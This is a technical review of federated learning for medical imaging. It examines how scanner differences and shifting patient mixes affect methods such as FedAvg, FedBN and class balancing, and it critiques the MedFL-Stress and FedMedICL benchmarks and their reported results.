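Hospitals can't remove these differences just by agreeing on settings. Scanners from two vendors can produce different signals with identical settings because the vendors shape the pulses and read out the signal differently, and mostly don't let users change this (Yang, Shomal-Zadeh and Gholipour, 2025, *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging*). The paper cites an experiment in which running the same open-source pulse program on two vendors' scanners cut the error between scanners in one measure of brain tissue by 35–50%,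 so a good part of that difference came from software.

Simulations imitate all this with a few simple operations on each pixel value $x$:

| Transform | Operation | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | $x^\gamma$ | A different contrast response |
| Gain and offset | $\alpha x + \beta$ | A different brightness scale |
| Noise | Add a random number to each pixel | A weaker signal |
| Blur | Average neighbouring pixels | Lower resolution |

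On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a gamma of 1.5 turns 0.25 into 0.13 and 0.81 into 0.73, so dark tissue loses half its brightness and bright tissue loses a tenth. Software given $\gamma$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ could undo the first two transforms, but noise and blur destroy detail that later processing cannot fully restore.

### Batch normalisation and FedBN

Many imaging networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which already correct for some scanner differences. Inside the network, each layer produces a set of signals called channels. Batch normalisation rescales each channel:

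$$\text{BN}(x) = a\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + b.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, $a$ and $b$ are a scale and an offset that the network learns, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the current batch of images. Once trained, the network instead uses running averages saved during training, so one patient's result doesn't depend on the other patients in the batch, as *Overcoming the Challenges of Batch Normalization in Federated Learning* (2024) explains.

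FedAvg averages these stored means and variances along with the model's other parameters, which can cause large normalization errors. Suppose a channel has mean 10 and standard deviation 2 at hospital A, and hospital B's scanner doubles every value, giving 20 and 4. Tissue that produces 12 at A then produces 24 at B. During training, each hospital normalizes with the statistics of its own batches, so both values become 1. The server then averages the means to 15 and the variances, 4 and 16, to 10. Normalized with these averages, the same tissue becomes −0.95 at A and 2.85 at B, although the later layers were trained on a value of 1 at both.

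The averaged variance also differs from the pooled data's variance, which is 35, because it leaves out the distance between the two hospitals' means. *Hybrid Batch Normalisation* (2025) identifies this use of averaged local statistics as the central difficulty.

*FedBN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed keeping all four quantities local to each hospital and averaging only the other layers on the server. The tissue in the example then has a value of 1 at both hospitals. *Siloed Federated Learning for Multi-Centric Histopathology Datasets* (Andreux, Ogier du Terrail and colleagues, 2020) had proposed a milder version, SiloBN, in which only $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ stay local.

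Andreux and colleagues trained similar networks with and without batch normalisation to find tumours on lymph-node slides from two hospitals. With ten local steps per round, FedAvg reached a mean AUC of 0.73 with batch normalisation and 0.92 without it. Pooled training and SiloBN both reached 0.94 with batch normalisation, so most of FedAvg's loss in that setting came from how it handled those layers. With one local step per round, however, FedAvg did better with batch normalisation (0.81) than without it (0.62), so removing it does not reliably improve FedAvg.

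Li, Zhang and colleagues tested FedBN on five collections of digit images, giving each client the same number of images and the same mix of digits. Accuracy rose from 62.9% with FedAvg to 71.0% with FedBN on photographs of house numbers, which look least like the rest, and by at most 1.5 points on the other four collections. On brain scans from four real hospitals, where the task was to recognise autism, FedBN's accuracy ranged from 2.1 points below FedAvg's to 2.9 points above it.

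A hospital outside the federation has no stored statistics. Both teams propose that it average the participants' learned $a$ and $b$ and compute $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from a batch of its own images, without needing diagnoses. With this method, FedBN beat FedAvg by only about one point on two sets of distorted digits that no client had trained on.

The new statistics also combine the effects of the scanner and the patients. If the batch contains many large, bright tumours, the mean rises, and the layer subtracts part of the signal that should reveal them.

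### MedFL-Stress: four hospitals from one dataset

Naseer, Azhar and Butt (2026), in *MedFL-Stress*, asked how much appearance shift harms the worst-off hospital. They used BraTS 2020, a public dataset with four types of MRI scan for each of 369 patients with brain tumours. They set aside 55 patients for testing and divided the other 314 almost equally among four simulated hospitals. They left hospital 1's images unchanged, applied a gamma of 1.5 to hospital 2's, applied a gain of 0.8 and an offset of 0.1 to hospital 3's, and added noise and a three-pixel blur to hospital 4's. The network outlined tumours on single slices, and the team scored it on held-out slices with each hospital's transform applied.

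The transforms came after the standard rescaling of each scan to mean zero and standard deviation one. If they had come first, the rescaling would have removed hospital 3's gain and offset exactly. Hospital 3 therefore represents a brightness difference that remains after preprocessing, which is harder to deal with than an ordinary difference in scanner gain.

The team compared pooled training with FedAvg, FedProx, FedBN and q-FedAvg. They ran each method once on all the data for 10 rounds, then repeated the four federated methods with five random seeds, 20 rounds and only 200 slices per hospital in each round:

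| Method | Mean Dice | Best hospital | Worst hospital | Gap | Worst hospital, five seeds | Gap, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.659 | 0.678 | 0.622 | 0.055 | not run | not run |
| FedAvg | 0.640 | 0.676 | 0.592 | 0.085 | 0.502 ± 0.018 | 0.087 |
| FedProx | 0.605 | 0.654 | 0.560 | 0.094 | 0.487 ± 0.018 | 0.103 |
| FedBN | 0.634 | 0.665 | 0.584 | 0.081 | 0.497 ± 0.033 | 0.086 |
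| q-FedAvg | 0.643 | 0.677 | 0.596 | 0.081 | 0.508 ± 0.019 | 0.094 |

FedAvg's mean Dice was only 0.019 below that of pooled training, but the best hospital lost 0.002 and the worst lost 0.030. The gap between them grew from 0.055 with pooled training to 0.085 with FedAvg. Naseer and colleagues therefore attribute about two thirds of the gap under FedAvg to appearance shift and one third to federation.

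This split rests on one run of each method. In the five-seed runs, FedAvg's gap typically differed from its average by about 0.008, so an increase of 0.030 is probably more than chance, unless pooled training varies much more. The label "appearance shift" also covers two problems. A shared model may fail to suit every kind of image, or one hospital's images may be harder to read because noise and blur hide the tumour's edge. Training a model on all the patients with hospital 4's transform, and on nothing else, would help separate the two, but the study didn't include this.

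FedProx had the lowest score at the worst-performing hospital in both settings. Its difference from FedAvg over five seeds has a p-value of 0.019, which would rise to 0.057 if multiplied by three to correct for the three comparisons the team made. The team suggests that the FedProx penalty keeps the worst-performing hospital's model too close to a shared model that favours clean images. That can't be the whole explanation, because the best-performing hospital also lost 0.022 in the full-data run.

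q-FedAvg had the highest worst-hospital score in both settings, but its lead over FedAvg was well within chance (p=0.436). Over five seeds its gap was wider than FedAvg's, since the best hospital gained more than the worst, the opposite of what the method is for.

FedBN's results varied most between seeds. Naseer and colleagues attribute this to the small samples, which make local statistics noisy. The design may also have contributed, because each batch in the five-seed runs drew new transform settings, with gamma anywhere from 0.5 to 2.0, so a hospital's statistics did not come from a single stable scanner.

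The results cover one dataset and only the strongest of the protocol's shift levels, so they don't show how the gap grows with severity. The Dice scores are hard to compare with those of 3D models because the study used 2D slices. The team also left out slices without a tumour, so the scores don't reflect how often a model would wrongly outline a tumour on those slices. No hospital trained alone, so the results don't show whether the worst-off hospital would have done better that way.

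### Is most of the gap due to the shift?

Fiszer, Ciupek and Malawski (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Validation of Various Normalization Methods for Brain Tumor Segmentation* but got a different result. All their scans came from one 3-tesla scanner. The six simulated hospitals had 82 patients each and differed only in how their software rescaled brightness, with one leaving its images raw. Mean Dice was 0.919 with pooled training, 0.906 with FedAvg and 0.916 with FedBN. The gaps between the best and worst hospitals were 0.02, 0.06 and 0.01, respectively.

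They also trained a separate model on each hospital's data alone, a comparison missing from MedFL-Stress. FedAvg beat the local model at five of the six hospitals. At the sixth, which used an aggressive form of histogram matching, FedAvg scored 0.86, the local model 0.88 and FedBN 0.91. The common test set had only 17 patients, so small differences may not hold up in a larger one.

FedBN's success there can't have come from stored means and variances, because the network used group normalisation, which computes them afresh from each image. The hospitals kept only the learned scale and offset local.

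Shiranthika and Saeedi (2026), in *When To Adapt?*, used four datasets as the four hospitals in each of six tasks. These are not controlled experiments, since the datasets differ in patients, cameras and annotators as well as appearance, but their pooled and FedAvg scores allow the same split for the three outlining tasks:

| Study and task | Gap, pooled | Gap, FedAvg | Added by federation |
|---|---|---|---|
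| Naseer and colleagues, brain tumours | 0.055 | 0.085 | 0.030 |
| Fiszer and colleagues, brain tumours | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Shiranthika and Saeedi, bowel polyps | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Shiranthika and Saeedi, skin lesions | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Shiranthika and Saeedi, breast tumours | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Federation accounts for anywhere from none to about two thirds of the gap, so the split in MedFL-Stress doesn't hold generally. The type of shift may explain part of the variation. A pooled model can learn to handle several brightness scales because the information is still in the image, so federation causes most of the gap in that case. Pooling can't recover edges that blur has erased, so some of the gap under blur remains even without federation.

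*Novel Methods for Catheter and Guidewire Segmentation in X-ray Fluoroscopy* (2026) simulated blur and loss of contrast at several sites. At the worst site, the wires almost vanished into the background, and every method had a Dice score of 0.02 to 0.03.

The polyp result shows that a small partner can lose a lot from federated training. FedAvg scored 0.44 on the smallest dataset, which has 196 images, compared with 0.79 for pooled training and 0.78 for a model trained on that dataset alone. FedBN raised the score to 0.66, still well below training alone. The test set for this dataset has only 19 images.

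The evidence on FedBN is mostly favourable. *FL-MedSegBench* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on nine segmentation tasks and found that methods with local batch normalisation consistently beat those that produce one shared model. In MedFL-Stress, however, FedBN did slightly worse than FedAvg on average.

### Making the images alike

Harmonisation changes the data but not the training method. The simplest version matches each hospital's brightness distribution to a common reference. More ambitious methods use a generative network to redraw an image as if it came from another scanner, but the network can distort anatomy or add artefacts. Yang and colleagues conclude that current methods can remove signs of the site an image came from, but that researchers still need to verify that the biological information remains.

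In Shiranthika and Saeedi's tuberculosis task, harmonisation improved FedAvg, but not enough to match models trained separately on each dataset. They scored chest X-ray classifiers with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaged over the four datasets, FedAvg reached 0.46, and the best harmonisation method raised this to 0.78. The separately trained models reached 0.86.

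The authors conclude that harmonisation beats personalised models when hospitals' images differ mainly in appearance. But Ditto, which trains a model for each hospital alongside the shared one, reached 0.84. Some of these results look unreliable. FedBN scored exactly 0 at all four hospitals, which suggests that training failed, and Ditto's perfect Dice of 1.0 on three of the four polyp datasets is implausible.

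Researchers can also harmonise measurements taken from images, such as the thickness of a brain region. The standard method, ComBat, models measurement $y_{ij}$ of patient $j$ at site $i$ as

$$y_{ij} = m + \phi(x_{ij}) + s_i + d_i\,\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $m$ is the overall mean, $\phi(x_{ij})$ is the effect of age, sex and diagnosis, $s_i$ is the site's offset, $d_i$ its scale and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ the remaining variation. Suppose the model expects 3.0 for a certain patient, and the site reads 0.2 too high with twice the usual spread. A reading of 3.6 then becomes $3.0 + (0.6-0.2)/2 = 3.2$.

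*Fed-ComBat* (Silva, Reguig and colleagues, 2026) fitted this model without pooling the data. Its results were comparable to those of the pooled version on 13,479 people from seven brain studies. One study consists mostly of children and young adults, and the others mainly of people over 60. Because the ages overlap so little, it is hard to tell from the data alone whether a difference comes from the scanner or from age.

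### From simulated to real scanners

Federated domain generalisation aims to train models that work at hospitals that took no part in training. One approach is to alter the training images at random, in the hope that images from a new scanner will resemble some of the altered ones. In *Federated Learning for Cross-Modality Medical Image Segmentation via Augmentation-Driven Generalization* (2026), this approach raised the Dice score for outlining the heart from 0.870 to 0.890 at an unseen CT centre and from 0.716 to 0.796 at an unseen MRI centre.

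In *A privacy-preserving federated learning framework for generalizable CBCT to synthetic CT translation*, Raggio, Zaffino and Spadea (2026) combined random alterations with a common brightness range, which they chose without moving any images. Their network turns the low-quality scans taken during radiotherapy into images like those of a full CT scanner. At a centre outside the federation, the average error was 75 units on the CT density scale, compared with 64 to 86 at the three participating centres. However, the outside centre used the same family of scanner as two of them.

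Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) had less success with real scanners in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, which did not use federated learning. They trained a network to rank patients by the severity of liver scarring, using 460 MRI examinations from three scanners. The network ordered 75% of patient pairs correctly (chance is 50%) when the test scanner was also represented in training, but only 65% when it was left out. Adding random gamma, uneven brightness, blur and noise during training, much the same transforms as in MedFL-Stress, gave 61% on the left-out scanner. The drop from 65% could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. After ComBat harmonization, a classifier could still tell the scanners apart almost perfectly.

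In the controlled experiments, every simulated hospital has the same kind of patients, so a gap can be attributed to the transforms. In the liver data, by contrast, 38% of examinations on one scanner showed cirrhosis, the most severe stage, compared with 61% and 52% on the other two, so a model can learn to use the scanner as a clue to the disease.

A software error in the same study blanked out the liver in a quarter of the examinations. On the first two scanners, 74 of the 93 patients with blanked-out livers had cirrhosis, compared with none of the 22 on the third. A second model, trained on measurements from the images, could therefore learn from the first two scanners to associate a blank with cirrhosis. Its AUC for cirrhosis on the third scanner was 0.73 when the training data included all three scanners, but 0.17, far worse than guessing, when the third was left out. A simulation that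 distorts every patient's image in the same way, regardless of disease, cannot produce this kind of failure.

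## How FedMedICL combines label, demographic and temporal shifts

In the scanner simulations, the hospitals had similar patients but different-looking images. FedMedICL, the benchmark that Alhamoud and colleagues presented at the medical-imaging conference MICCAI in 2024, leaves the images unchanged but gives each simulated hospital a different mix of patients, which changes over time. The "CL" in its name stands for "continual learning", which means training a model on data that arrive in stages.

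### From one dataset to many hospitals

FedMedICL starts with a public dataset that records an attribute of each patient, such as age, and divides the patients into $m$ groups by that attribute. It then distributes the images among $K$ hospitals, where $p_i^k$ is the share of hospital $k$'s images that come from group $i$. A hospital is balanced if all its shares are close to $1/m$ and skewed if at least one is far above $1/m$. With three age groups, a balanced hospital has about a third of its images from each, while a skewed one might have 60% from the oldest. Each federation contains hospitals of both types.

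FedMedICL then divides each hospital's images into $T$ successive parts, called tasks. The model chooses from the same set of diagnoses in every task, and only the patients change. In the localized split, the mix of patients at each hospital changes independently of the mix at other hospitals.

In an invented example, a skewed hospital has four tasks of equal size. The disease affects 2% of patients under 40, 5% of those aged 40 to 59 and 10% of those aged 60 or over, at every hospital and at all times.

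| | Under 40 | 40 to 59 | 60 or over | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 20% | 10% | 70% | 7.9% |
| Task 2 | 50% | 20% | 30% | 5.0% |
| Task 3 | 10% | 40% | 50% | 7.2% |
| Task 4 | 0% | 10% | 90% | 9.5% |
| All four | 20% | 20% | 60% | 7.4% |

The oldest group shrinks at this hospital between tasks 1 and 2, but it could grow at another. All the hospitals train on their first task at the same time, then move on to their second together, so the shared model has to adapt to several unrelated changes at once.

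Alhamoud and colleagues chose four tasks to imitate the seasons, since a flu season, for instance, can change who is in hospital. The order of the tasks is artificial, though, because they built the tasks from patients' attributes rather than scan dates.

The published definitions aren't quite enough to rebuild the split, because Alhamoud and colleagues give no number for "far above $1/m$" and don't report how many hospitals are skewed. A reader needs the released code for these details, which includes a training script for each dataset with the settings they used.

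### The six datasets

Five of the datasets are public collections. The team made the sixth, CheXCOVID, by adding COVID-19 cases to CheXpert.

| Dataset | Images | Labels | Attribute | Imbalance factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 2 | Age | 9.6 |
| CheXCOVID | Chest X-rays, some showing COVID-19 | 3 | Age | 10.8 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Photographs of skin conditions | 3 | Skin type | 5.4 |
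| HAM10000 | Close-up images of pigmented skin lesions | 7 | Age | 58.3 |
| PAPILA | Photographs of the back of the eye, for glaucoma | 3 | Age | 5.2 |
| OL3I | Abdominal CT scans, for heart-disease risk | 2 | Age | 22.1 |

The imbalance factor (IF) is the number of images with the most common label divided by the number with the rarest. *Improving Glaucoma Diagnosis Assembling Deep Networks and Voting Schemes* reports that PAPILA has 333 healthy eyes, 87 with glaucoma and 68 with suspected glaucoma, which gives a factor of $333/68 \approx 4.9$. The benchmark lists 5.2, perhaps because the team calculated it on a subset of the images. With only two labels, the rarer label's share of the images is $1/(1+\text{IF})$, which is 9.4% in CheXpert and 4.3% in OL3I. HAM10000 has seven labels, and its factor compares only the most common and the rarest.

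The paper is inconsistent about which attribute the team used to split PAPILA. The main text, including the version in the conference proceedings, gives skin type for PAPILA and age for all the other datasets. The table in the published appendix gives age for PAPILA and skin type for Fitzpatrick17k. The appendix is almost certainly right, and the main text probably names PAPILA where it means Fitzpatrick17k. In their reply to the conference's reviewers, Alhamoud and colleagues mention skin type as the attribute for Fitzpatrick17k, and *MEDFAIR* (2022), an earlier fairness benchmark that includes both datasets, lists only age and sex for PAPILA.

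PAPILA (Kovalyk, Morales-Sánchez and colleagues, 2022) contains photographs of both eyes of each patient. Splitting the dataset by image can put a patient's left eye in the training set and the right eye in the test set, which may make the model look better than it is. Alhamoud and colleagues don't mention whether they kept each patient's images in the same set.

### Training settings

Each dataset has ten hospitals, except CheXpert, the largest, which has 50. In each round, a hospital takes five training steps on batches of ten images, and the server then averages the models. Each task lasts several rounds, but the paper doesn't give the number. The model is always a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network with 18 layers. The experiments took about 550 hours in total on graphics processors, and a single run on CheXpert took a full day.

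FedMedICL sets the number of hospitals for each dataset to keep clients similar in size across datasets, but this can't hold for PAPILA. Its 488 images give each hospital about 49, or 12 per task, before any are set aside for testing. HAM10000 has roughly 10,000 images, which gives each hospital about 1,000, or 250 per task. In one round, a PAPILA hospital would go through its 12 images about four times, while a HAM10000 hospital would use a fifth of its 250.

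### Seven ways to train, and a reference

In the baseline, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), each hospital trains alone to minimise the average loss on its own images. FedMedICL treats the ERM score as the minimum a federated method should achieve. Plain FedAvg uses the same local training but averages the hospitals' models after each round.

The other six methods come from different branches of machine learning, and each deals with one kind of problem. In the federated versions, prefixed "F-", each hospital trains locally with the method and the server averages the results as in FedAvg.

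*Class balancing* (F-CB) draws training batches so that each diagnosis appears equally often. If a hospital has 90 healthy patients and 10 ill ones, a round of five batches of ten images contains about 25 images of each kind, so each ill patient's image is used 2.5 times on average and each healthy patient's 0.28 times. Repeating images takes no extra effort to implement, but the network may memorise the few ill patients instead of learning what the disease looks like. The risk is greatest in HAM10000, where an image with the rarest diagnosis is drawn about 58 times as often as one with the most common.

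*Group balancing* (F-GB) does the same for patient groups. In task 2 of the invented hospital, a third of each batch would come from each age group, and 5.7% of the images would show the disease. The rate would be the same at every other hospital with patients in all three groups. Group balancing can therefore remove label shift that comes from age, but a rare disease would still be rare in each batch. It also can't add patients from a group the hospital doesn't have, like the under-40s in task 4.

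Class balancing also changes the age mix. In task 2, patients aged 60 or over make up 30% of all patients but 60% of ill patients, so balancing raises their share of the batches to 44%.

To counter forgetting, a hospital using *experience replay* (F-ER) mixes stored images from past tasks into its current batches. In task 4, for example, the invented hospital could still train on images of some younger patients from task 2. The images never leave the hospital, but it has to be allowed to keep them, and the results depend on how many it stores.

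*CRT* (classifier re-training, or F-CRT) has two stages. First, the whole network trains on ordinary batches. Then the layers that extract image features stay fixed while the last layer, which turns those features into a diagnosis, trains again on class-balanced batches. The idea is that the network learns features best from the natural mix of cases and needs balance only for the final decision.

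*MixUp* (F-MixUp) blends pairs of training images together with their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)y_2.$$

With $\lambda = 0.7$, an image of a melanoma and one of a harmless mole become a single blended image labelled 70% melanoma and 30% mole. This discourages the network from making overconfident predictions.

*SWAD* (F-SWAD) averages a network's parameters over the course of training instead of keeping only the final ones. The average tends to lie in a flat region of the loss, where small parameter changes raise the loss only slightly, and models there often perform better on unfamiliar data. F-SWAD therefore averages parameters both over training steps within each hospital and over hospitals at the server.

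None of these methods was designed to handle differences between clients in a federation. The benchmark doesn't include FedProx, SCAFFOLD, q-FedAvg or FedBN, so it compares ways of training within each hospital while keeping the server's aggregation rule the same.

### LTR accuracy

Ordinary accuracy would reward a model for ignoring rare diseases, so the team uses long-tailed recognition accuracy, or LTR accuracy. With $L$ diagnoses, of which diagnosis $j$ has $N_j$ test images,

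$$\text{LTR} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \frac{\text{correct answers for diagnosis } j}{N_j}.$$

If 90% of patients are healthy and 10% are ill, a model that classifies everyone as healthy has 90% accuracy but an LTR accuracy of only $(100\% + 0\%)/2 = 50\%$. A model that correctly classifies 80% of healthy patients and 70% of ill ones has a lower accuracy, 79%, but a higher LTR accuracy, 75%.

A model that always gives the same answer has an LTR accuracy that depends on the number of labels. It is 50% on CheXpert and OL3I, 33% on the three datasets with three labels, and 14% on HAM10000. An LTR accuracy of 50% therefore only matches this baseline on OL3I but would be far above it on HAM10000.

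LTR accuracy and AUC can differ sharply. If a model gave every ill patient a 0.4 probability of illness and every healthy patient 0.1, its AUC would be a perfect 1. But with two labels, the model predicts whichever has a probability above 0.5, so it would classify everyone as healthy and have an LTR accuracy of 50%. After a reviewer asked for AUC, Alhamoud and colleagues agreed to report both.

The choice of score also favours some methods over others. A well-calibrated model trained on ordinary batches picks the diagnosis with the highest $P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$, which maximises accuracy. To maximise LTR accuracy, it should pick the one with the highest $P(x \mid y)$, regardless of how common each diagnosis is. In OL3I, the ordinary model would choose the rarer label only when $P(x \mid y)$ was more than 22.1 times as high for that label as for the other, whereas a model maximising LTR accuracy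 should choose it whenever that ratio is above 1.

Class balancing trains the model as if all diagnoses were equally common, which moves the threshold from 22.1 to about 1. In effect, it trains directly for the score used to rank the methods. CRT does something similar in its second stage, but FedAvg, MixUp, SWAD and experience replay don't. Hospitals could also train with FedAvg and then correct the outputs for prevalence, using the earlier label-shift formula. The benchmark doesn't include this baseline, which would show how much of class balancing's benefit comes from the threshold alone.

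LTR accuracy is noisy when a diagnosis is rare. PAPILA has 68 images of suspected glaucoma, which is fewer than two per hospital and task on average. If a local test set contained one such image, a single prediction would change the score by 33 percentage points. If it contained none, the formula would divide by zero, and FedMedICL doesn't explain how that case is handled.

### Testing on local patients and on a shared hold-out set

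Each hospital has four local test sets, one per task, each with the same mix of patients as that task's training images. After each task, FedMedICL tests the hospital's model on the current test set and all the earlier ones, then averages LTR accuracy over the hospitals. After task 3, for example, the invented hospital's model is tested on patients from tasks 1, 2 and 3, but not yet on those from task 4.

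This test measures both how well a model adapts to new patients and how well it keeps its performance on old ones, but an average combines the two. A model that scores 80% on an old task and 60% on the current one averages 70%, as does a model with those scores reversed. The first has been slow to adapt to the new patients, while the second may have lost performance on the old ones. The average can also fall from one task to the next simply because the new patients are harder to diagnose.

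The second test comes after task 4, when the team runs each hospital's final model on one shared hold-out set with the same demographic mix as the original dataset. For the invented hospital's model, this set can include many more young patients than it last trained on. FedMedICL accurately describes this as a test on new demographic distributions, though the groups may not be new to the federation. The hold-out images come from the same collection as the training images, so this isn't an external test.

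Both tests report an average over hospitals. Reporting worst-client performance or separate scores by age or skin type would require a further breakdown, which the team has the attributes to calculate.

### A simulated epidemic

A second kind of split introduces a disease that no hospital has seen. Five hospitals train on part of CheXCOVID, and the team sets the share of COVID-19 patients in each task:

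| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hospitals with a fast outbreak | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Two hospitals with a slow outbreak | 0% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| All five, if equal in size | 0% | 6% | 34% | 74% |

In task 2, the two slower hospitals have no COVID-19 cases of their own, but the shared model they receive has already trained on cases from the other three. The test therefore measures whether federated learning can prepare a hospital for an epidemic before its own cases arrive. After each task, Alhamoud and colleagues score COVID-19 and the older diagnoses separately, so they can tell slow learning from forgetting, which they can't do in the main test.

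The COVID-19 cases come from one collection and the rest from CheXpert, which predates the pandemic. A network could therefore get some of its accuracy on COVID-19 from differences between the collections, such as contrast or cropping, rather than from signs of the disease.

### Which shifts the benchmark contains

| Shift | Splits by age or skin type | COVID-19 split |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Set directly | Not set |
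| Temporal | Set directly, through the patient mix | Set directly, through the disease rate |
| Label | By-product of the patient mix | Set directly |
| Appearance | Only what comes with age or skin type | Only what comes with the two collections |

In the main experiments, the team controls who the patients are, and differences in disease rates follow from that. *MEDFAIR* breaks down disease rates by age or skin type and finds that they differ between groups, so a change in patient mix does produce label shift. The size of that shift is limited, however. In the invented example, any mix of ages gives a disease rate between 2% and 10%. Real hospitals can differ by more, for instance if one of them is a referral centre for the disease.

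An imbalance factor of 58.3 means that one diagnosis is rare in HAM10000 as a whole, and it would still be rare if every hospital had an identical sample. Imbalance within each hospital is a separate problem from differences between hospitals, although Alhamoud and colleagues list label imbalance among their distribution shifts. In these experiments, the imbalance within hospitals can be severe even when the differences between them are mild.

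Patients' ages can also affect the images. The team found that average image contrast in patients over and under 60 differed by 0.40 standard deviations in PAPILA, but by only 0.14 in HAM10000 and 0.01 in CheXpert. These differences come from the patients rather than the equipment.

The benchmark does not include scanner differences between hospitals. A conference reviewer objected and suggested splitting the data by manufacturer, scanner model or software. Alhamoud and colleagues replied that their code could split by manufacturer with small additions. That would need a dataset with several kinds of equipment, but all of PAPILA's photographs were taken with a single camera model. The reviewer also asked for data from real separate hospitals. The team, whose largest federation has 50 sites, answered that public collections of this kind usually cover two to five, too few to represent a national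 system such as the UK's, which has more than 2,000.

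## What FedMedICL found, and how far its results reach

Class balancing, one of the simplest methods in FedMedICL, had the highest LTR accuracy on five of the six datasets; group balancing did best on the sixth, PAPILA. SWAD and CRT had done well in MEDFAIR and in SubpopBench, another benchmark of differences between patient groups, but neither came first on any FedMedICL dataset. Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that progress on one type of shift at a time isn't enough for hospitals that face several at once.

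No method consistently did better than class balancing on the shared hold-out set either. Methods that did well on the hospitals' own test patients also tended to do well on the hold-out images.

The size of the lead is hard to judge because the paper plots the scores but gives almost no exact numbers. When a conference reviewer asked for them, Alhamoud and colleagues replied that the graphs cover more than 50 experiments. Running eight methods (counting hospitals that train alone) once each on six datasets already makes 48, and the COVID-19 runs add more, so most results probably rest on a single run. Chance could therefore have decided the order of methods with similar scores.

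The five wins are also weaker evidence than they seem. CheXCOVID is CheXpert with COVID-19 cases added, so a method that suits one will probably suit the other. On OL3I, class balancing scored about 50%, which a model can get by giving every patient the same answer. The remaining wins, on chest X-rays and two kinds of skin image, are convincing.

None of these scores measures group fairness. Mean LTR accuracy is averaged over diagnoses and then over hospitals, with patients of all ages counted together, so a method could raise it while widening the accuracy gap between old and young patients. The same limitation applies to group balancing's win on PAPILA and to the hold-out test on "new demographic distributions", which gives one score for the whole mix of patients.

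### The two exceptions

Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that group balancing did best on PAPILA because age affects the images more there than class imbalance does. They note that the contrast difference between older and younger patients' images was largest in PAPILA, at 0.40 standard deviations. They also cite evidence that the eye's structure changes with age, and MEDFAIR's finding of a large accuracy gap between age groups on this dataset.

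A difference of 0.40 is modest, though. If contrast follows a bell curve in each age group, a random image from the higher-contrast group has more contrast than a random image from the other group 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The team compared only three datasets this way, and PAPILA differs from the other two in more than contrast. It is by far the smallest, with about 12 images per hospital and task, so its ranking is the most likely to be due to chance. The team could check by rerunning group balancing on PAPILA with patients assigned to groups at random. If group balancing still came first, age would not be the reason.

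The team attributes class balancing's poor result on OL3I to extreme class imbalance. That can't be the whole explanation, because class balancing worked on HAM10000, which has a larger imbalance factor. FedAvg's AUC on OL3I was 0.669, so the model had learned something about who was at risk. If the scores of ill and healthy patients follow two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give an LTR accuracy of about 62%. A hospital could therefore probably do much better than class balancing did by lowering the plain FedAvg model's threshold.

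Class balancing alone should have moved the threshold to about the right place. It may have failed because the network memorised the few ill patients repeated in training, which would leave it no better at recognising new ones.

### Learning COVID-19 without losing the older diagnoses

In the simulated epidemic, COVID-19 spreads quickly at three hospitals and more slowly at the other two. After task 1, no model could recognise COVID-19, since none had seen a case. From then on, the methods diverged:

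- Hospitals training alone were slow to learn COVID-19 and forgot much of what they had learned about the older diagnoses.
- With experience replay, performance on the older diagnoses stayed stable, but COVID-19 detection barely improved in task 2.
- With class balancing or group balancing, the models learned COVID-19 quickly but got worse at the older diagnoses.

Part of the first result follows from how the scenario is set up. In task 2, two of the five hospitals have no COVID-19 cases, so they can't learn to detect the disease without partners. If the score is the mean over the five hospitals, as in the main test, hospitals training alone can't average more than 60% at that stage. The published discussion treats the five hospitals as a group and doesn't report how much the two without cases gained from having partners.

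The difference between replay and balancing comes partly from how often the network sees each disease. The table shows the share of training images that are COVID-19 images at a hospital with a fast outbreak. The replay shares are calculated on the assumption that half of each batch comes from storage, drawn equally from all earlier tasks.

| | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary batches | 10% | 50% | 90% |
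| Class balancing | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Experience replay | 5% | 28% | 55% |

In task 2, a class-balanced network is trained on more than six times as many COVID-19 images as one trained with replay, which is consistent with their different learning speeds. The forgetting of older diagnoses is harder to explain. By task 4, these diagnoses make up two thirds of the class-balanced images, compared with a tenth in ordinary batches, so class balancing should help the network retain them.

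Repeating the same images may again be the problem. Only 10% of the hospital's new patients in task 4 have an older diagnosis. If those patients have CheXpert's usual mix of labels, the rarer of the two older labels accounts for under 1% of all the images, and class balancing draws each image with that label about 35 times as often as ordinary sampling would. The network could memorise these few images and still lose its general ability to recognise the condition. Group balancing's speed is also unexplained. Balancing by age would raise the share of COVID-19 images only if COVID-19 patients came mostly from an otherwise rare age group.

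Alhamoud and colleagues call for methods that learn new diseases quickly and still retain old ones. An obvious candidate, which they didn't test, is to store old images and combine them with new ones when drawing class-balanced batches. COVID-19 would still fill a third of each batch, but the rest would come from patients seen over several years instead of the few who arrived during the outbreak.

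### Do single-shift benchmarks mislead?

Alhamoud and colleagues infer more broadly that results from benchmarks with one type of shift may not apply in real hospitals. SWAD and CRT did lose their lead in FedMedICL, but the number of shifts wasn't the only change from MEDFAIR. The team also divided the data among many hospitals, fed the images in over time and ranked the methods by a different score.

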